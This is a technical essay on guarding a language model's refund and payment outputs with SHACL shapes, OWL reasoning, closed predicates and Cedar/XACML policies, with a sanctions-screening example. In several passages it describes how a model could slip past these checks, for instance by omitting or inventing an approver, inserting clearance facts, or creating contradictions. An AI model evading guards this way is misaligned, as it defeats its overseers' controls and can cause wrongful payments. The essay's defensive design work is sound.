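Tesseract Academy's *The open-world hole* measures how often validation misses invented terms. The consultancy generated 100 clean graphs for each of three public vocabularies: schema.org, which describes things like products and offers on web pages; IES4, a British government vocabulary; and a pair of biomedical ontologies. It then copied each graph and added one or two plausible but non-existent terms to the copy. All 300 altered graphs passed validation against ordinary hand-written shapes. A checker that looks up every class and relation in the vocabulary flagged all 300, with no false alarms on the clean graphs.

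Tesseract Academy promotes that checker as part of its own software, and both scores follow from how it built the test. Adding a term to a valid graph cannot produce a violation if no shape mentions the term and no shape is closed. A lookup will always flag a term that the testers have confirmed is absent from the vocabulary. The test correctly demonstrates SHACL's semantics, but it does not estimate how many invented terms go undetected in practice, because no language model wrote the graphs. A model may well replace the real term with an invented one, as in the consultancy's own example of priceBracket for schema.org's priceRange. A shape with a minimum count on priceRange would report that mistake.

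Oudshoorn and colleagues call SHACL closed-world, which is correct in the usual sense because a SHACL validator treats an unrecorded fact as false. The consultancy Tesseract Academy calls it open-world, but by this it means that the validator doesn't forbid unlisted terms.

In *SHACL validates shapes, not vocabulary*, the consultancy Tesseract Academy also argues that core SHACL cannot express a vocabulary check. This claim seems too strong, because a shape can target everything that has a class and restrict the permitted classes to a list. The W3C draft also lets a shape target every node that meets a given condition, so one closed shape with a long enough list could cover the relations in a whole graph. For schema.org, that list would have 1,521 entries. A program could generate it, but a separate lookup is simpler, and the consultancy might reasonably prefer one.

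Invented names can appear in the shapes as well as in the data. *PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to translate written policies into SHACL. It reports that a model asked to write shapes directly makes up property names, so the shapes match no real data. In a test on 15 rules from the GDPR, the European data protection law, 1 rule got exactly the right property name this way, compared with 11 when the model had a fixed vocabulary to choose from.

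Their system turns an obligation into a minimum count of one and a prohibition into a maximum count of zero. A wrong name in an obligation makes every record fail, which somebody will soon notice, but in a prohibition it lets every record pass, so the reports look clean. The shop should therefore test a prohibition on a record that violates it before relying on it.

### Correct refunds that the guard rejects

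The main drawback of checking the record is that the guard blocks some correct but incomplete outputs. The shape rejects the first refund even if a manager approved it and the customer's email just didn't give a name. The guard also rejects a refund from a manager who started yesterday and isn't on the staff list yet. If the model writes one account in two formats, the guard counts it as two accounts.

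A program can sometimes supply what is missing. *Automatically Building and Updating a Knowledge Graph of MLIP Models* describes a language-model system that collects information on machine-learned models of the forces between atoms.

In this 2026 system, SHACL shapes test the collected graph for completeness, among other things. When the validator finds a violation, a second language-model step uses the report and the original sources to repair the graph. The system repeats this until the validator finds no new problems. For example, the graph for one model, AlchemBERT, was missing its pre-training dataset. The repair step added the dataset, and the next validation confirmed that the violation was gone.

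The second validation shows only that the field now has a value, which may be wrong. This is a serious weakness for the shop, because a model can easily pass a minimum count by inventing an approver, just as it can pass a consistency check by leaving the approver out. Dana is the obvious name to write, and the shape accepts it whether or not Dana gave approval. A repair step should therefore take the approver from a source the model doesn't write, such as the approval system's log, or ask the manager.

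With that precaution, rejecting incomplete refunds seems reasonable. A rejection makes the customer wait a little longer while somebody finds the missing name, but if the shop pays the wrong person, it may never recover the money. Some rules are also about the record itself. If auditors require a named approver for every payment, an unrecorded approval breaks the rule even if someone did approve the payment.

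Stopping because a record is incomplete is harder to justify when stopping itself does harm, as it would if a hospital system withheld an urgent drug because a form lacked a signature. It is also harder to justify when gaps are normal and nobody can fill them. A check that required complete annotations would reject most of the partly annotated photographs that Herron and colleagues used, without finding any errors.

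## Which verdict a guard gives when a fact is missing

The shop's program has to send a refund or hold it, even when the record doesn't show whether the refund is allowed. The guard's decision in that case is its default verdict. This default depends on both the world assumption and whether the guard requires a reason to block or a reason to allow, so a closed-world guard can be lenient and an open-world guard can be strict.

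### Four guards and one payment

Suppose the shop must not pay anyone under government sanctions, and it owes a customer called Vera a refund. The shop has a copy of the sanctions list, and Vera isn't on it. Open-world reasoning leaves undecided whether she is sanctioned, while closed-world reasoning concludes that she isn't.

The guard also needs a decision rule. K stands for all the axioms and facts the guard has, and S(v) stands for "Vera is sanctioned". For a closed-world guard, K includes the negations that the closed-world assumption adds.

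$$\text{Block only if shown forbidden:}\quad \text{block} \iff K \vdash S(v)$$

$$\text{Allow only if shown permitted:}\quad \text{allow} \iff K \vdash \neg S(v)$$

| World assumption | Decision rule | Vera is on the list | A check has cleared Vera | Neither is on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Block only if shown forbidden | Block | Allow | Allow |
| Open | Allow only if shown permitted | Block | Allow | **Block** |
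| Closed | Block only if shown forbidden | Block | Allow | Allow |
| Closed | Allow only if shown permitted | Block | Allow | Allow |

All four guards agree when the record settles whether someone is sanctioned. When it doesn't, only the open-world guard that needs a reason to allow a payment will hold it. The decision rule makes no difference to the two closed-world guards, because they count everyone as either sanctioned or not sanctioned.

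A closed-world guard can still block an action when a fact is missing, if the rule requires that fact to be recorded. If the shop pays only people recorded as cleared, a missing clearance counts as no clearance, and the guard blocks Vera's refund. Likewise, the SHACL shape rejected bot7 because it required the approver to be a recorded manager. The shop could also declare only the sanctions list complete and use open-world reasoning for everything else.

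### When the list is out of date

"Allow if not listed" is safe only while the list is current. The US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC (2022), describes a case at MidFirst Bank where it wasn't. OFAC added two of the bank's customers to its list at 12:36 p.m. on 21 September 2020. Between 2:00 and 5:48 that afternoon, the bank processed five transactions for them totalling $604,000, of which $400,000 only moved between one customer's own accounts. Over the next two weeks it processed another 29, worth about $9,900 in total.

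The bank paid a vendor to screen its customers. The vendor checked new customers and those whose details had changed every day, but checked all customers only once a month. The bank had misread the contract and believed the daily check covered everyone. Even a nightly check of everyone would have come too late for most of the money, because 98% of it moved within six hours of the listing.

A current list can also be incomplete. Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule*, a law firm's guide for companies, explains that OFAC treats a company as blocked if blocked persons together own at least half of it, whether or not the company is listed. Suppose two listed people own 30% and 25% of a company. If the shop has a record of only the 30% stake, a closed-world guard counts only 30% blocked ownership and lets the shop pay the company.

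Complete ownership records may not be enough either. In 2025 OFAC fined the venture capital firm GVA Capital about $216 million for managing a sanctioned oligarch's investments. The firm had a legal opinion that the investing entity was not blocked, because no blocked person owned at least half of it. OFAC found that the firm knew the oligarch still had an interest in the investment. A guard that applied only the sanctions list and the ownership rule would have made the same mistake.

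### Waiting until permission is entailed

The open-world guard in the second row would block payments to Vera and the partly recorded company until it could derive that the payee was not sanctioned. A sanctions list alone doesn't allow this, since it lists only people who are sanctioned. Unless the shop adds an axiom such as PassedCheck ⊑ ¬Sanctioned ("nobody who has passed the compliance check is sanctioned"), the guard blocks every payment. To pay Vera, the shop also needs a record that she has passed the check.

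This guard also prevents a model from getting a payment approved by omitting facts, as it could with a consistency check, since deleting facts can never create an entailment.

It might still succeed by adding PassedCheck(v), much as adding Manager(bot7) would let the second refund satisfy the SHACL shape. The shop should therefore accept clearances only from its compliance system.

The axioms can also lead the reasoner to permit too much. If the shop permits any refund that has a manager as approver, the reasoner will permit the refund with no recorded approver and the one that names bot7, because it infers that a manager approved each one. The axioms behind those inferences need to become constraints that the recorded data must satisfy.

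### The cost of blocking

A guard that allows a payment only when the known facts show it is permitted will block some legitimate payments. If one in a thousand undecided payments would go to a sanctioned recipient, blocking all the undecided payments delays 999 legitimate ones for each prohibited one it stops. The shop has to accept these delays to enforce a hard constraint, but it has good reason to keep the number of undecided payments small.

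European banks met this problem with instant transfers, which settle within ten seconds. According to the European Union's 2024 regulation on instant payments, banks that screened both parties to every transfer flagged a very high number of them. The large majority did not involve anyone under sanctions, but the banks could not verify this in time, so they rejected the flagged transfers. A 2022 European Union impact assessment listed these rejections among four main obstacles to the use of instant euro payments.

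Since 9 January 2025, the EU's Instant Payments Regulation has required banks to stop screening certain instant transfers one by one, as Hogan Lovells' *The Instant Payment Regulation and EU restricted party screening* explains. Banks instead check their own customers against EU asset freezes at least daily, and again as soon as a new measure takes force. These transfers go through unless a bank has already found a match. This follows the "allow if not listed" rule, but banks put much more effort into keeping the records current.

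That seems a sensible tradeoff for banks, which know their customers and can see when the official list changes. Checking customers in advance wouldn't help with a missing approval, because it can't show whether a manager approved a particular refund.

### A third verdict

A guard that returns only "allow" or "block" gives the same answer for a sanctioned recipient and an unchecked one. A three-valued guard separates the two cases. It returns "permitted" if the facts entail permission, "forbidden" if they entail a prohibition, and "undecided" if they entail neither. SecureGARD, a guard for AI agents that use tools, has similar verdicts called ready, waiting and forbidden. A fully closed-world guard does not need the third verdict here because it already treats the missing fact as false.

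"Undecided" means that another fact might change the outcome. The shop's program can then block the payment permanently, ask a person, or look for the fact and run the check again. It should hold the payment in the meantime.

XACML, an access-control standard from the standards body OASIS, sets out a procedure for fetching the fact. One program, the *decision point*, evaluates the policies, and another, the *enforcement point*, carries out the result:

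1. The enforcement point sends a request, and the decision point finds that a required fact is missing.
2. The decision point returns "Indeterminate" with a missing-attribute code, and it may list the facts it needs.
3. The enforcement point may add those facts and resubmit the request.
4. The decision point evaluates the request again. If it still reports missing facts, it must not list any that the original request supplied.

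The last condition stops the two programs from looping over the same fact. But new facts don't guarantee permission. If Vera's compliance check finds a match, the second evaluation should forbid the payment.

Asking a person works well if that person knows the answer. Under the EU regulation, if the name a payer types almost matches the name on the account, the bank shows the payer the registered name so that the payer can decide whether to go ahead. Payers know whom they meant to pay, but they usually don't know whether that person is under sanctions, so a compliance officer would have to answer that question.

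The program must also keep the request for help separate from permission. *Not every authorization decision is allow or deny*, an article by the software vendor Cerbos, gives an example close to the shop's policy, with a refund limit of 500. The guard denies a refund over the limit and attaches a note that it needs a manager's approval. The note can start an approval process, but the verdict remains a denial, so a program that ignores the note still doesn't send the money.

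### Permission from a contradiction

Contradictory facts entail every statement, including that an action is permitted. Suppose the records show that Vera passed the compliance check, and the government then adds her to its sanctions list. If the shop records Sanctioned(v) without removing PassedCheck(v), the two facts contradict each other under the axiom PassedCheck ⊑ ¬Sanctioned. A guard that checks only whether the facts entail permission for Vera's refund will find that they do.

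The guard gets the same answer for every other payment, including payments to people nobody has checked. In the earlier case of a chatbot approver recorded a day too late, the consistency guard blocked every later refund, whereas an entailment guard with no consistency test would pay them all. A model could cause this by accident, since any contradiction in its output has the same effect, even one unrelated to the payment.

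The guard should therefore work in this order:

1. Test whether the axioms, the stored facts and the output are consistent. If they aren't, block the payment and report the contradiction.
2. If they entail that the payment is forbidden, block it.
3. If they entail that it is permitted, allow it.
4. Otherwise, return "undecided".

If the guard skipped the first step but kept the second, it would still block the payment, because contradictory facts also entail the prohibition. But it would report every payment as forbidden, and staff would look for the fault in the payments instead of the records.

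### When the facts change after the check

A closed-world permission can become invalid when a single fact is added. At 12:35 p.m. on the day of the MidFirst listing, a closed-world guard with a perfect copy of the list would have concluded that neither customer was sanctioned. A minute later OFAC added their names, and the same guard would have blocked them. Both verdicts would have been correct when given, but a program that saved the first and acted on it at 2:00 would have broken the rules.

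Open-world reasoning doesn't avoid this problem. A new fact can't cancel an entailment, but it can contradict the facts that support it, as Vera's listing did. The guard then blocks everyone until somebody repairs the records.

The shop can prevent that contradiction by recording only what the check established, such as "Vera was not on version 812 of the list", which remains true even when version 813 adds her name. The permission rule can then require a clearance against the newest version, so Vera's old clearance no longer counts and no contradiction affects anyone else's payment.

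XACML requires the decision point to treat the facts it has looked up as fixed during an evaluation, so that one decision doesn't mix old and new values, but those facts can still change before the payment. OASIS also warns that an attacker could record a legitimate message and replay it later, when its information is out of date.

A guard can narrow the gap by checking just before the payment and giving each permission a short expiry time. If the facts are in the shop's own database, the program can lock them until the payment is complete. It can't lock a government's list, so it has to watch for changes and recheck any payments still waiting. After the violations, MidFirst arranged to receive notice of every list update and to rescreen all its customers each time.

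### Languages that deny by default

Designers of access-control languages have had to make these choices explicitly. Cedar, an open-source language, has *permit* and *forbid* policies. According to its documentation, Cedar allows a request only if at least one permit policy is satisfied and no forbid policy is. If no policy is satisfied, it denies the request. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes the same default for AgentCore, Amazon's platform for AI agents.

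XACML leaves more to the people who set it up.

| Situation | Cedar | XACML 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No policy applies | Deny | "NotApplicable", and the enforcement point determines what happens |
| One policy permits and another forbids | Deny | Depends on the chosen method of combining results |
| A fact is missing | An unrecorded group membership is false; reading a missing attribute is an error | No value by default; "Indeterminate" if the policy marks the fact as required |
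| A policy produces an error | Cedar skips the policy | "Indeterminate", which the combining method then handles |

Denying by default doesn't make every policy safe when a fact is missing. Here are two Cedar policies for the shop, where the resource is the recipient's account:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
unless { resource in Group::"sanctioned" };

permit (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
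when { resource in Group::"cleared" };
```

If no record puts Vera's account in either group, Cedar treats both memberships as false. The first policy then permits her refund, because the missing membership satisfies its condition. The second policy doesn't permit it, and Cedar denies by default, so a shop that used only the second policy would hold the payment.

OASIS warns against such negative rules in XACML. One of its examples permits access unless the person is a credit risk. If the guard can't find out who is a credit risk, it may give access to one. Sometimes the person can hide the fact through privacy settings. In another example, everyone in an engineering department except secretaries may change the source code. When the department merges with one whose secretaries are called administrative assistants, the old rule lets those assistants change the code too.

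When a policy reads a missing attribute, the policy language Cedar raises an error. *Cedar* (2024), a paper on the language's design, reports that its designers considered returning a special "null" value instead. The error makes Cedar skip the policy, and skipping a forbid policy can let a request through.

One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023) gives an example with two policies. One permits all connections, and the other forbids connections to an administrator's endpoint unless `viaAdminNetwork` is true. When a call comes from outside the administrators' network, the application omits this value instead of setting it to false. Cedar can't evaluate the forbid policy without the value, so it skips that policy and allows the connection.

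Cedar's designers defend skipping policies that produce errors because, otherwise, an application with 100 working policies could suddenly deny everything when the 101st had an error. That is a fair concern for a large service, but for payments I think the shop should override any Allow that comes with an error. It can do this because Cedar reports errors alongside the verdict. The shop can also prevent many of these errors with Cedar's validator, which compares policies with a description of the application's data and detects those that read an optional value without first checking that it exists.

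XACML handles errors more selectively. When it combines policies, it can track whether a failed rule could have produced a Permit, a Deny or either. A guard that denies by default can safely ignore an error in a rule that could only have permitted the payment, but it should block the payment if the failed rule could have forbidden it. This would avoid most of the sudden denials that worried Cedar's designers without skipping any prohibitions.

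XACML does not guarantee denial by default. Its basic enforcement point has no defined behaviour for "NotApplicable" or "Indeterminate". A *deny-biased* enforcement point denies access in both cases, and a *permit-biased* one allows it. According to a note elsewhere in the standard, an enforcement point must deny access without an explicit Permit, which contradicts the permit-biased option.

OASIS strongly recommends against treating "NotApplicable" as permission unless the rules can match every way of writing a request. Many web servers do treat it as permission, and a web address can have several equivalent spellings. If a rule meant to block an address matches only one spelling, a request that uses another returns "NotApplicable" and is allowed, much as the misspelt relation aprovedBy passed the consistency check.

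The names of the combining methods can also mislead. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft successor to XACML that isn't tied to XML, keeps the four decisions and includes a method called *deny-unless-permit*. Under this method, a single Permit decides the result however many other rules return Deny, even though the name sounds like the strictest choice. To get Cedar's behaviour, the shop would need the *deny-overrides* method, in which one Deny decides the result, and a deny-biased enforcement point.

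## Combining open-world inference with closed-world checks

A closed-world check can report a false violation when a fact is missing from the database but follows from the ontology. In an example from Oudshoorn and colleagues, a database contains the facts hasPetBird(linda, blu) and hasPet(john, ace), and a shape requires both owners to have at least one pet. John passes, but Linda fails because the validator finds no hasPet value for her, even though the ontology contains the axiom hasPetBird ⊑ hasPet ("anyone's pet bird is also their pet").

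The shop would have the same problem if one branch used an older approval system that writes signedOffBy instead of approvedBy. Adding signedOffBy ⊑ approvedBy to the ontology wouldn't help, because an ordinary SHACL validator ignores it. The W3C standard requires validators to follow subclass statements, such as "every supervisor is a manager", but leaves all other reasoning optional.

### Infer first, then validate

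The usual remedy is to run a reasoner before the validator. The reasoner adds every fact that follows from the axioms, and the validator checks the enlarged data. Linda passes once the reasoner has added hasPet(linda, blu). A refund that Dana signed off in the older system passes in the same way.

Inference can also make the check stricter. The refund shape did not apply to r1 when the model wrote only paidTo(r1, acc1). With the axiom ∃paidTo.⊤ ⊑ Refund ("anything paid to something is a refund"), the reasoner adds Refund(r1), so the validator tests r1.

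The shop still has to choose which axioms the reasoner may use. One test is whether the shop would pay out money based on a fact inferred from the axiom. A sign-off in the older system is an approval, so the axiom that says so can go into the ontology. "Whatever approves is a manager" fails this test, as the bot7 example showed, so it belongs only in the shapes.

### When an axiom implies something without a name

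So far, every inferred fact has been about named things, and there has been only one smallest set of facts to add. Inferring first is no longer well defined when an axiom implies that something exists without naming it.

Suppose the data describe John as a pet owner whose only recorded pet, Ace, is a hamster. The ontology contains PetOwner ⊑ ∃hasPet.⊤ ("every pet owner has a pet"), and a shape requires all of John's pets to be hamsters. The data already satisfy the axiom, so a reasoner need not add anything, and John passes.

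However, one common method, Skolemisation, gives every axiom of this kind its own unnamed individual, even when a recorded individual would satisfy the axiom. John then has a second pet, and no fact makes it a hamster, so John fails the check. This completion is also minimal by the method's own standard, because each axiom must have a separate individual.

This could make the shop reject a valid refund. Suppose its shape allows only approvers from a fixed list, and the reasoner uses the axiom "every refund has some manager as approver". Dana, who is on the list, approved r4. Skolemisation adds a second, unnamed approver who isn't on the list, so the validator rejects r4.

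The extra individuals can also make a bad record pass. In another of Oudshoorn and colleagues' examples, Linda is a pet owner whose winged pet, Blu, is a bird. The ontology has three axioms: every pet owner has a pet, every pet owner has a winged pet, and every winged pet is a pet. A shape requires Linda to have a pet that is not a bird. Skolemisation adds two unnamed pets, and since neither is recorded as a bird, Linda passes. For a guard, this is the worse error. A rule requiring a non-trainee approver could be satisfied by one that the reasoner had added.

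### Why truth in every completion is too strict

One could avoid choosing a completion by requiring the shape to be true in all of them, as entailment does. This works well for shapes without negation but fails for those with negation, even in very simple cases.

Suppose the data contain only the facts that Linda has a pet, Blu, and that Blu is a bird, and there are no axioms. The shape requires Linda to have a pet that is not a dog. An ordinary validator passes Linda because Blu is not listed as a dog. But no axiom prevents Blu from being both a bird and a dog, so the shape is false in some completions of the data, and Linda fails if it must hold in all of them.

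An axiom that no bird is a dog would fix this case. A shape that requires John to have no dangerous pets is harder to fix. Even with an axiom that all hamsters are harmless, John has other pets that are dangerous in some completions.

Maximum counts have the same problem because they are negated minimum counts. In some completions, r4 pays a second account that nobody recorded, so no refund could pass "at most one account" unless an axiom already guaranteed that limit.

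Oudshoorn and colleagues conclude that a better definition should agree with ordinary validation when the ontology is empty, and let the axioms change the result only where they are relevant.

### Validating the core

Their solution is to validate a single completion that contains no redundant individuals. A program could construct it as follows:

1. Add every fact about named things that follows from the axioms.
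2. For each thing, find the axioms that require it to be related to something else, and check whether an existing neighbour already meets each requirement.
3. Add an unnamed individual for each requirement that is still unmet. If one requirement includes another, add an individual only for the stronger one.
4. Repeat the second and third steps for the new individuals.

This procedure adds no pets for John, because he already has Ace. It adds none for Linda either, because Blu is both her pet and her winged pet. John therefore passes the hamster shape, and Linda fails the shape that requires a pet other than a bird.

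The result is *universal*, meaning that one can map it into every other model of the axioms and data while keeping all names fixed and all facts true. It is also a *core*, which roughly means that one cannot map it onto a smaller part of itself in this way. The completion with Linda's two extra pets is not a core, because mapping both onto Blu keeps every fact true.

Oudshoorn and colleagues prove that a consistent set of axioms and data has exactly one universal core, apart from the choice of unnamed individuals, if the axioms are in a language called normalised Horn-ALCHIQ. This covers a large part of OWL but excludes conclusions with "or". "Infer first" then has a definite meaning again:

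$$(T, A) \text{ validates } G \iff \mathrm{can}(T, A) \text{ validates } G$$

Here T stands for the axioms, A for the recorded facts, G for the shapes with their targets, and can(T, A) for the core.

Outside this language, the core may not be unique. Suppose "above" is transitive, so if B is above A and C is above B, then C is above A. Every clerk has a manager and an auditor above them, every manager has an auditor above them, and every auditor has a manager above them. For a single clerk, one core is an endless chain of alternating managers and auditors that starts with a manager, and another is the same kind of chain starting with an auditor. A shape that requires some manager to have no auditor below them passes in the first core and fails in the second.

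Counting axioms cause a different problem. If every large refund needs at least two approvers and the data already lists two, the core should add none. But a standard method for rewriting such axioms into simpler ones introduces new classes that the recorded approvers don't belong to, so the core of the rewritten ontology adds two more, for a total of four.

Core models make the result of inference definite, but some inferences are still unsuitable for a guard. If the shop's ontology includes "every refund has some manager as approver", the core gives r1 an unnamed manager as approver, and only the version of the refund shape with a fixed list of approvers still rejects r1. This axiom, too, belongs only in the shapes.

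### What the combination costs

A core can be infinite. If every manager reports to some manager, the core for Dana may contain an endless chain of unnamed managers, which no program can build in full. Oudshoorn and colleagues instead build a finite description of the core and use it to rewrite the shapes. A validator can then check the rewritten shapes against the named individuals alone.

How long validation with an ontology takes depends on what counts as input. If the ontology, the shapes and the data may all grow, the problem is EXPTIME-complete, so every correct algorithm needs exponential time on some inputs. If only the data grow, it is PTIME-complete, so it can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the data. Validation without an ontology is also PTIME-complete in this second case, for the version of SHACL that they study.

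Validation can take exponential time even when the ontology uses only three simple kinds of axiom and the shapes don't use negation. In the proof, the axioms turn a single fact into an infinite tree in which every node has two children. The shapes label each node with a stage of a computation, and its children with the two possible next stages. Validating the root then means deciding whether the computation accepts its input, which can take exponential time.

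This helps a guard because a shop changes its ontology and shapes far less often than its refunds, so a program can do the computationally heavy part in advance.

The rewriting doesn't cover counts or closed shapes, which is a more immediate limitation. The shop would have to check its limit of one account and its ban on unlisted relations separately, against the raw data.

### Rewriting the shapes with SHAcOWL

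Oudshoorn, Gorczyca and Arndt (2026), in *Rewrite Once, Validate Anywhere*, exclude unnamed individuals to get a practical tool. Their program, SHAcOWL, which appeared in August 2026, takes an ontology and a set of shapes and produces new shapes that any standard validator can use.

The ontology must be in a restricted language, OWL EL⁻. Its axioms can put things in a class or add a relation between two things, but they cannot imply the existence of anything new. Each data set A therefore has one smallest completion, $A_T$. If C stands for the original shapes and G for their targets, SHAcOWL produces $C_T$ and $G_T$ such that, for every data set A:

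$$A_T \text{ validates } (C, G) \iff A \text{ validates } (C_T, G_T)$$

So validating the raw data against the new shapes gives the same verdict as inferring first and validating afterwards.

For a small ontology one can do the rewriting by hand. Take the shop's two useful axioms, signedOffBy ⊑ approvedBy and ∃paidTo.⊤ ⊑ Refund. The refund shape becomes:

```
ex:RefundShape a sh:NodeShape ;
  sh:targetClass ex:Refund ;
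  sh:targetSubjectsOf ex:paidTo ;
  sh:property [
    sh:path [ sh:alternativePath
              ( ex:approvedBy ex:signedOffBy ) ] ;
    sh:minCount 1 ;
    sh:class ex:Manager
  ] ;
  sh:property [
    sh:path ex:paidTo ;
    sh:maxCount 1
  ] .
```

The new target covers everything that has a paidTo value, whether or not the model labels it a refund. The alternative path matches an approval under either name.

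The rewriting handles chains of relations similarly. Suppose a company that is part of a group has the same owners as the group. In the rewritten shape, the path to an owner becomes "any number of partOf steps, then one ownedBy step".

SHAcOWL treats targets more generally than this example does, because it may take several axioms to infer that something is a refund. It tests everything in the data against the condition "this is not a refund, or it satisfies the refund shape", where "refund" includes anything the axioms imply is a refund.

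The language cannot express "every refund has some manager as approver", a restriction that suits a guard. Also, if a shape counts a relation up to two or more, the ontology may not contain an axiom stating that another relation is included in the counted one. The shop's limit of one account is such a count, because it means "not at least two", so the shop couldn't add refundedTo ⊑ paidTo.

The benchmark consisted of 1,500 randomly generated problems, each with an ontology, shapes and data. Each method had ten minutes for reasoning or rewriting and another ten for validation, except pySHACL's built-in reasoning, which had twenty minutes for both together. All the results below except the last row use the Jena validator.

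| Method | Problems solved | Average reasoning or rewriting time |
|---|---|---|
| SHAcOWL | 1,500 | 2.5 seconds |
| Pellet, a reasoner | 1,313 | 105 seconds |
| HermiT, a reasoner | 1,299 | 123 seconds |
| JFact, a reasoner | 597 | 380 seconds |
| pySHACL with built-in OWL reasoning | 1,393 | 38 seconds, including validation |

On the 1,254 problems that nearly all the methods solved, SHAcOWL averaged 1.3 seconds, compared with 26 for Pellet and 44 for HermiT. Validation with Jena then took 1.4 seconds on average in each case.

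The comparison is somewhat unfair to the reasoners, which support much more of OWL than these ontologies use. The data also violated the shapes in 1,444 of the 1,500 problems, so the benchmark is good evidence about speed but weaker evidence that the program accepts the records it should. For that, one has to rely on the theorem and on a correct implementation of it.

Rewriting also makes violation reports harder to read. In a small example from the paper, rewriting turned one shape into a chain of four that depend on one another. The shop's staff would need a simpler explanation of why a refund is on hold.

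### Declaring some relations complete

The methods above use some statements for inference and others for checks. *The Data Complexity of Ontology-Mediated Queries with Closed Predicates* (Lutz, Seylan and Wolter, 2018) studies a way to do both in one logic. One declares certain classes and relations *closed*, meaning that the data list all their members, and leaves the rest open. In OpenStreetMap, for example, one might treat the geographical data as complete but not the annotations.

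Reasoning then considers only the models in which every closed class or relation contains exactly what the data list. For a closed class P, data A and interpretation I, the condition is:

$$P^{I} = \{a : P(a) \in A\}$$

An axiom that uses only closed names acts as an integrity constraint. Suppose the shop closes Refund, approvedBy and Manager. Then r1 cannot have an unnamed approver, so it contradicts the first axiom, and bot7 cannot be a manager, so r2 contradicts the second. The simple consistency guard, which previously accepted both refunds, blocks them with the same axioms. A learned model can no longer avoid the check by leaving out the approver, because deleting a fact from a closed relation makes that fact false.

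Closing only some of these names can be a serious mistake. Suppose the shop closes Manager but leaves approvedBy open, and its only managers are Dana in Leeds and Erik in York. Either Dana or Erik must have approved r1, but the facts don't determine which, so the reasoner can derive only that the approving manager is from Leeds or York.

Forty such refunds have 2⁴⁰ possible combinations of approvers, about a trillion, and a reasoner may have to search many of them to answer one query. Lutz and colleagues prove that some queries are coNP-hard in the size of the data by using such undecided choices to encode the true-or-false variables of a hard logic puzzle. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for coNP-hard problems. For all the description logics they study, answering queries is also in coNP, so it gets no harder than this.

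They also work out exactly when this happens in DL-Lite, a simple description logic that underlies one of OWL's standard subsets. Roughly, an ontology is *unsafe* if it requires members of some class to be related, through an open relation, to members of a closed class. The shop's axioms do this when only Manager is closed. Every unsafe ontology has at least one coNP-hard query. If an ontology is safe, a program can translate all the usual queries into ordinary database queries. Testing whether an ontology is safe takes polynomial time.

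With a safe ontology and consistent data, closing a relation never adds an answer to these queries. This limits its use for learning more from the data, but it matters less to the shop, which wants to detect contradictions. An ordinary database query can detect them for any safe ontology. If the shop closes approvedBy along with Manager, its axioms about approvers become safe. Its limit of one account needs a separate check, because DL-Lite cannot count.

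Some queries can still be answered efficiently over an unsafe ontology. Lutz and colleagues show that in DL-Lite, queries solely about named things, such as "Did Dana approve r1?", remain ordinary database queries as long as no axiom makes an open relation a subset of a closed one. For queries in general, though, no program can always determine which ones can be answered efficiently if both classes and relations may be closed.

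### Closing the sanctions list

In the sanctions example, the shop has a full copy of the government's list but only partial information about who owns which company. It can close a class called Listed and leave Sanctioned open. Suppose two axioms hold:

$$\text{Listed} \sqsubseteq \text{Sanctioned}$$

$$\text{Person} \sqcap \text{Sanctioned} \sqsubseteq \text{Listed}$$

The first means that everyone on the list is sanctioned, and the second means that a private person is sanctioned only if they are on the list.

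| Payee | On the list? | What follows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A listed person | Yes | Sanctioned | Forbidden |
| Vera, a private person | No | Not sanctioned | Permitted |
| A company with one known 30% owner, who is listed | No | Neither | Undecided |

These verdicts are more useful than those from either approach alone, because the strict open-world guard held Vera's refund and the closed-world guard paid the company.

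Closing the class Sanctioned itself would be a mistake, because the data could become inconsistent. This would happen if the shop's ontology derived that an unlisted company is sanctioned through its owners, but the closed class left that company out. The shop also has to take the class Person from verified customer records. Otherwise, a language model could get a company paid by describing it as a person.

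Reasoning with these two axioms takes little computation because they don't imply any unnamed individuals. The pattern that requires heavy computation would return if the shop closed a register of shareholders, added an axiom that every company has some owner on the register, and left the ownership relation open.

### Which methods are fast enough to run before every action

Inferring first and validating afterwards is the least suitable method, because each new refund changes the data and the reasoner has to run again. In the SHAcOWL benchmark, Pellet's median time was 1.2 seconds on the problems it finished, but the slowest took almost ten minutes and more than 180 timed out. A reasoner that updates its earlier conclusions might handle small changes faster, but the benchmark didn't include one.

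SHAcOWL does the reasoning in advance. The rewriting took at most 15.6 seconds, and the shop would have to repeat it only when the ontology or the shapes change. Each payment then needs only validation. Validation with Jena took a median of 1.3 seconds and at most 6.9, on data sets that averaged about 110,000 facts at the hardest level. Much of the median was probably start-up time, since the benchmark restarted the validator for each problem and even the quickest run took 0.9 seconds, so a validator that stays running should be faster.

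That is fast enough for refunds, and even the slowest run would fit within the ten seconds European banks have for an instant transfer. It may be too slow for a program that takes many small actions every second, unless the guard checks only the records each action affects.

Checking data with closed predicates should also be fast when the ontology is safe, because the check is an ordinary database query. Lutz and colleagues prove that such a query exists but don't measure its running time. Oudshoorn and colleagues say in the SHAcOWL paper that the more general rewriting based on core models has also remained theoretical. For now, the shop's best option is to use rewritten shapes and keep its ontology within OWL EL⁻.

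The choice of validator matters, though. pySHACL returned errors on 892 of the 1,500 rewritten problems because the version in the benchmark accepted shapes nested at most 30 levels deep. A later version lets users raise that limit. As with Cedar's errors, the payment program should hold the refund whenever validation ends in an error.

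## Constraints built into a network's output layer

Reasoners and SHACL validators check a record after a model has produced it. If the model only chooses from a fixed list of labels, programmers can instead build the rules into the network's last step, so that it can't produce a forbidden combination. Most work of this kind concerns multi-label classifiers, networks that give each input a separate yes or no for every label.

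Suppose the shop trains a classifier that reads each refund email and decides whether to apply the labels Pay ("pay this refund now") and Approved ("a manager approved it"). The only rule is that Pay requires Approved.

### When every label gets a yes or a no

The language model could pass a consistency check by leaving out the approver, but the classifier can't leave out Approved, because it must output yes or no for it.

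Suppose an output leaves k labels undecided. There are then 2ᵏ ways to complete it. A consistency check accepts the output if at least one completion satisfies the rules. A closed-world check looks only at the completion in which all k labels are "no". When k is zero, there is just one completion and both checks test it. So if the rules T mention only labels on the list, and the output O gives each of them a yes or a no, then

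$$T \cup O \text{ has a model} \iff O \text{ satisfies } T$$

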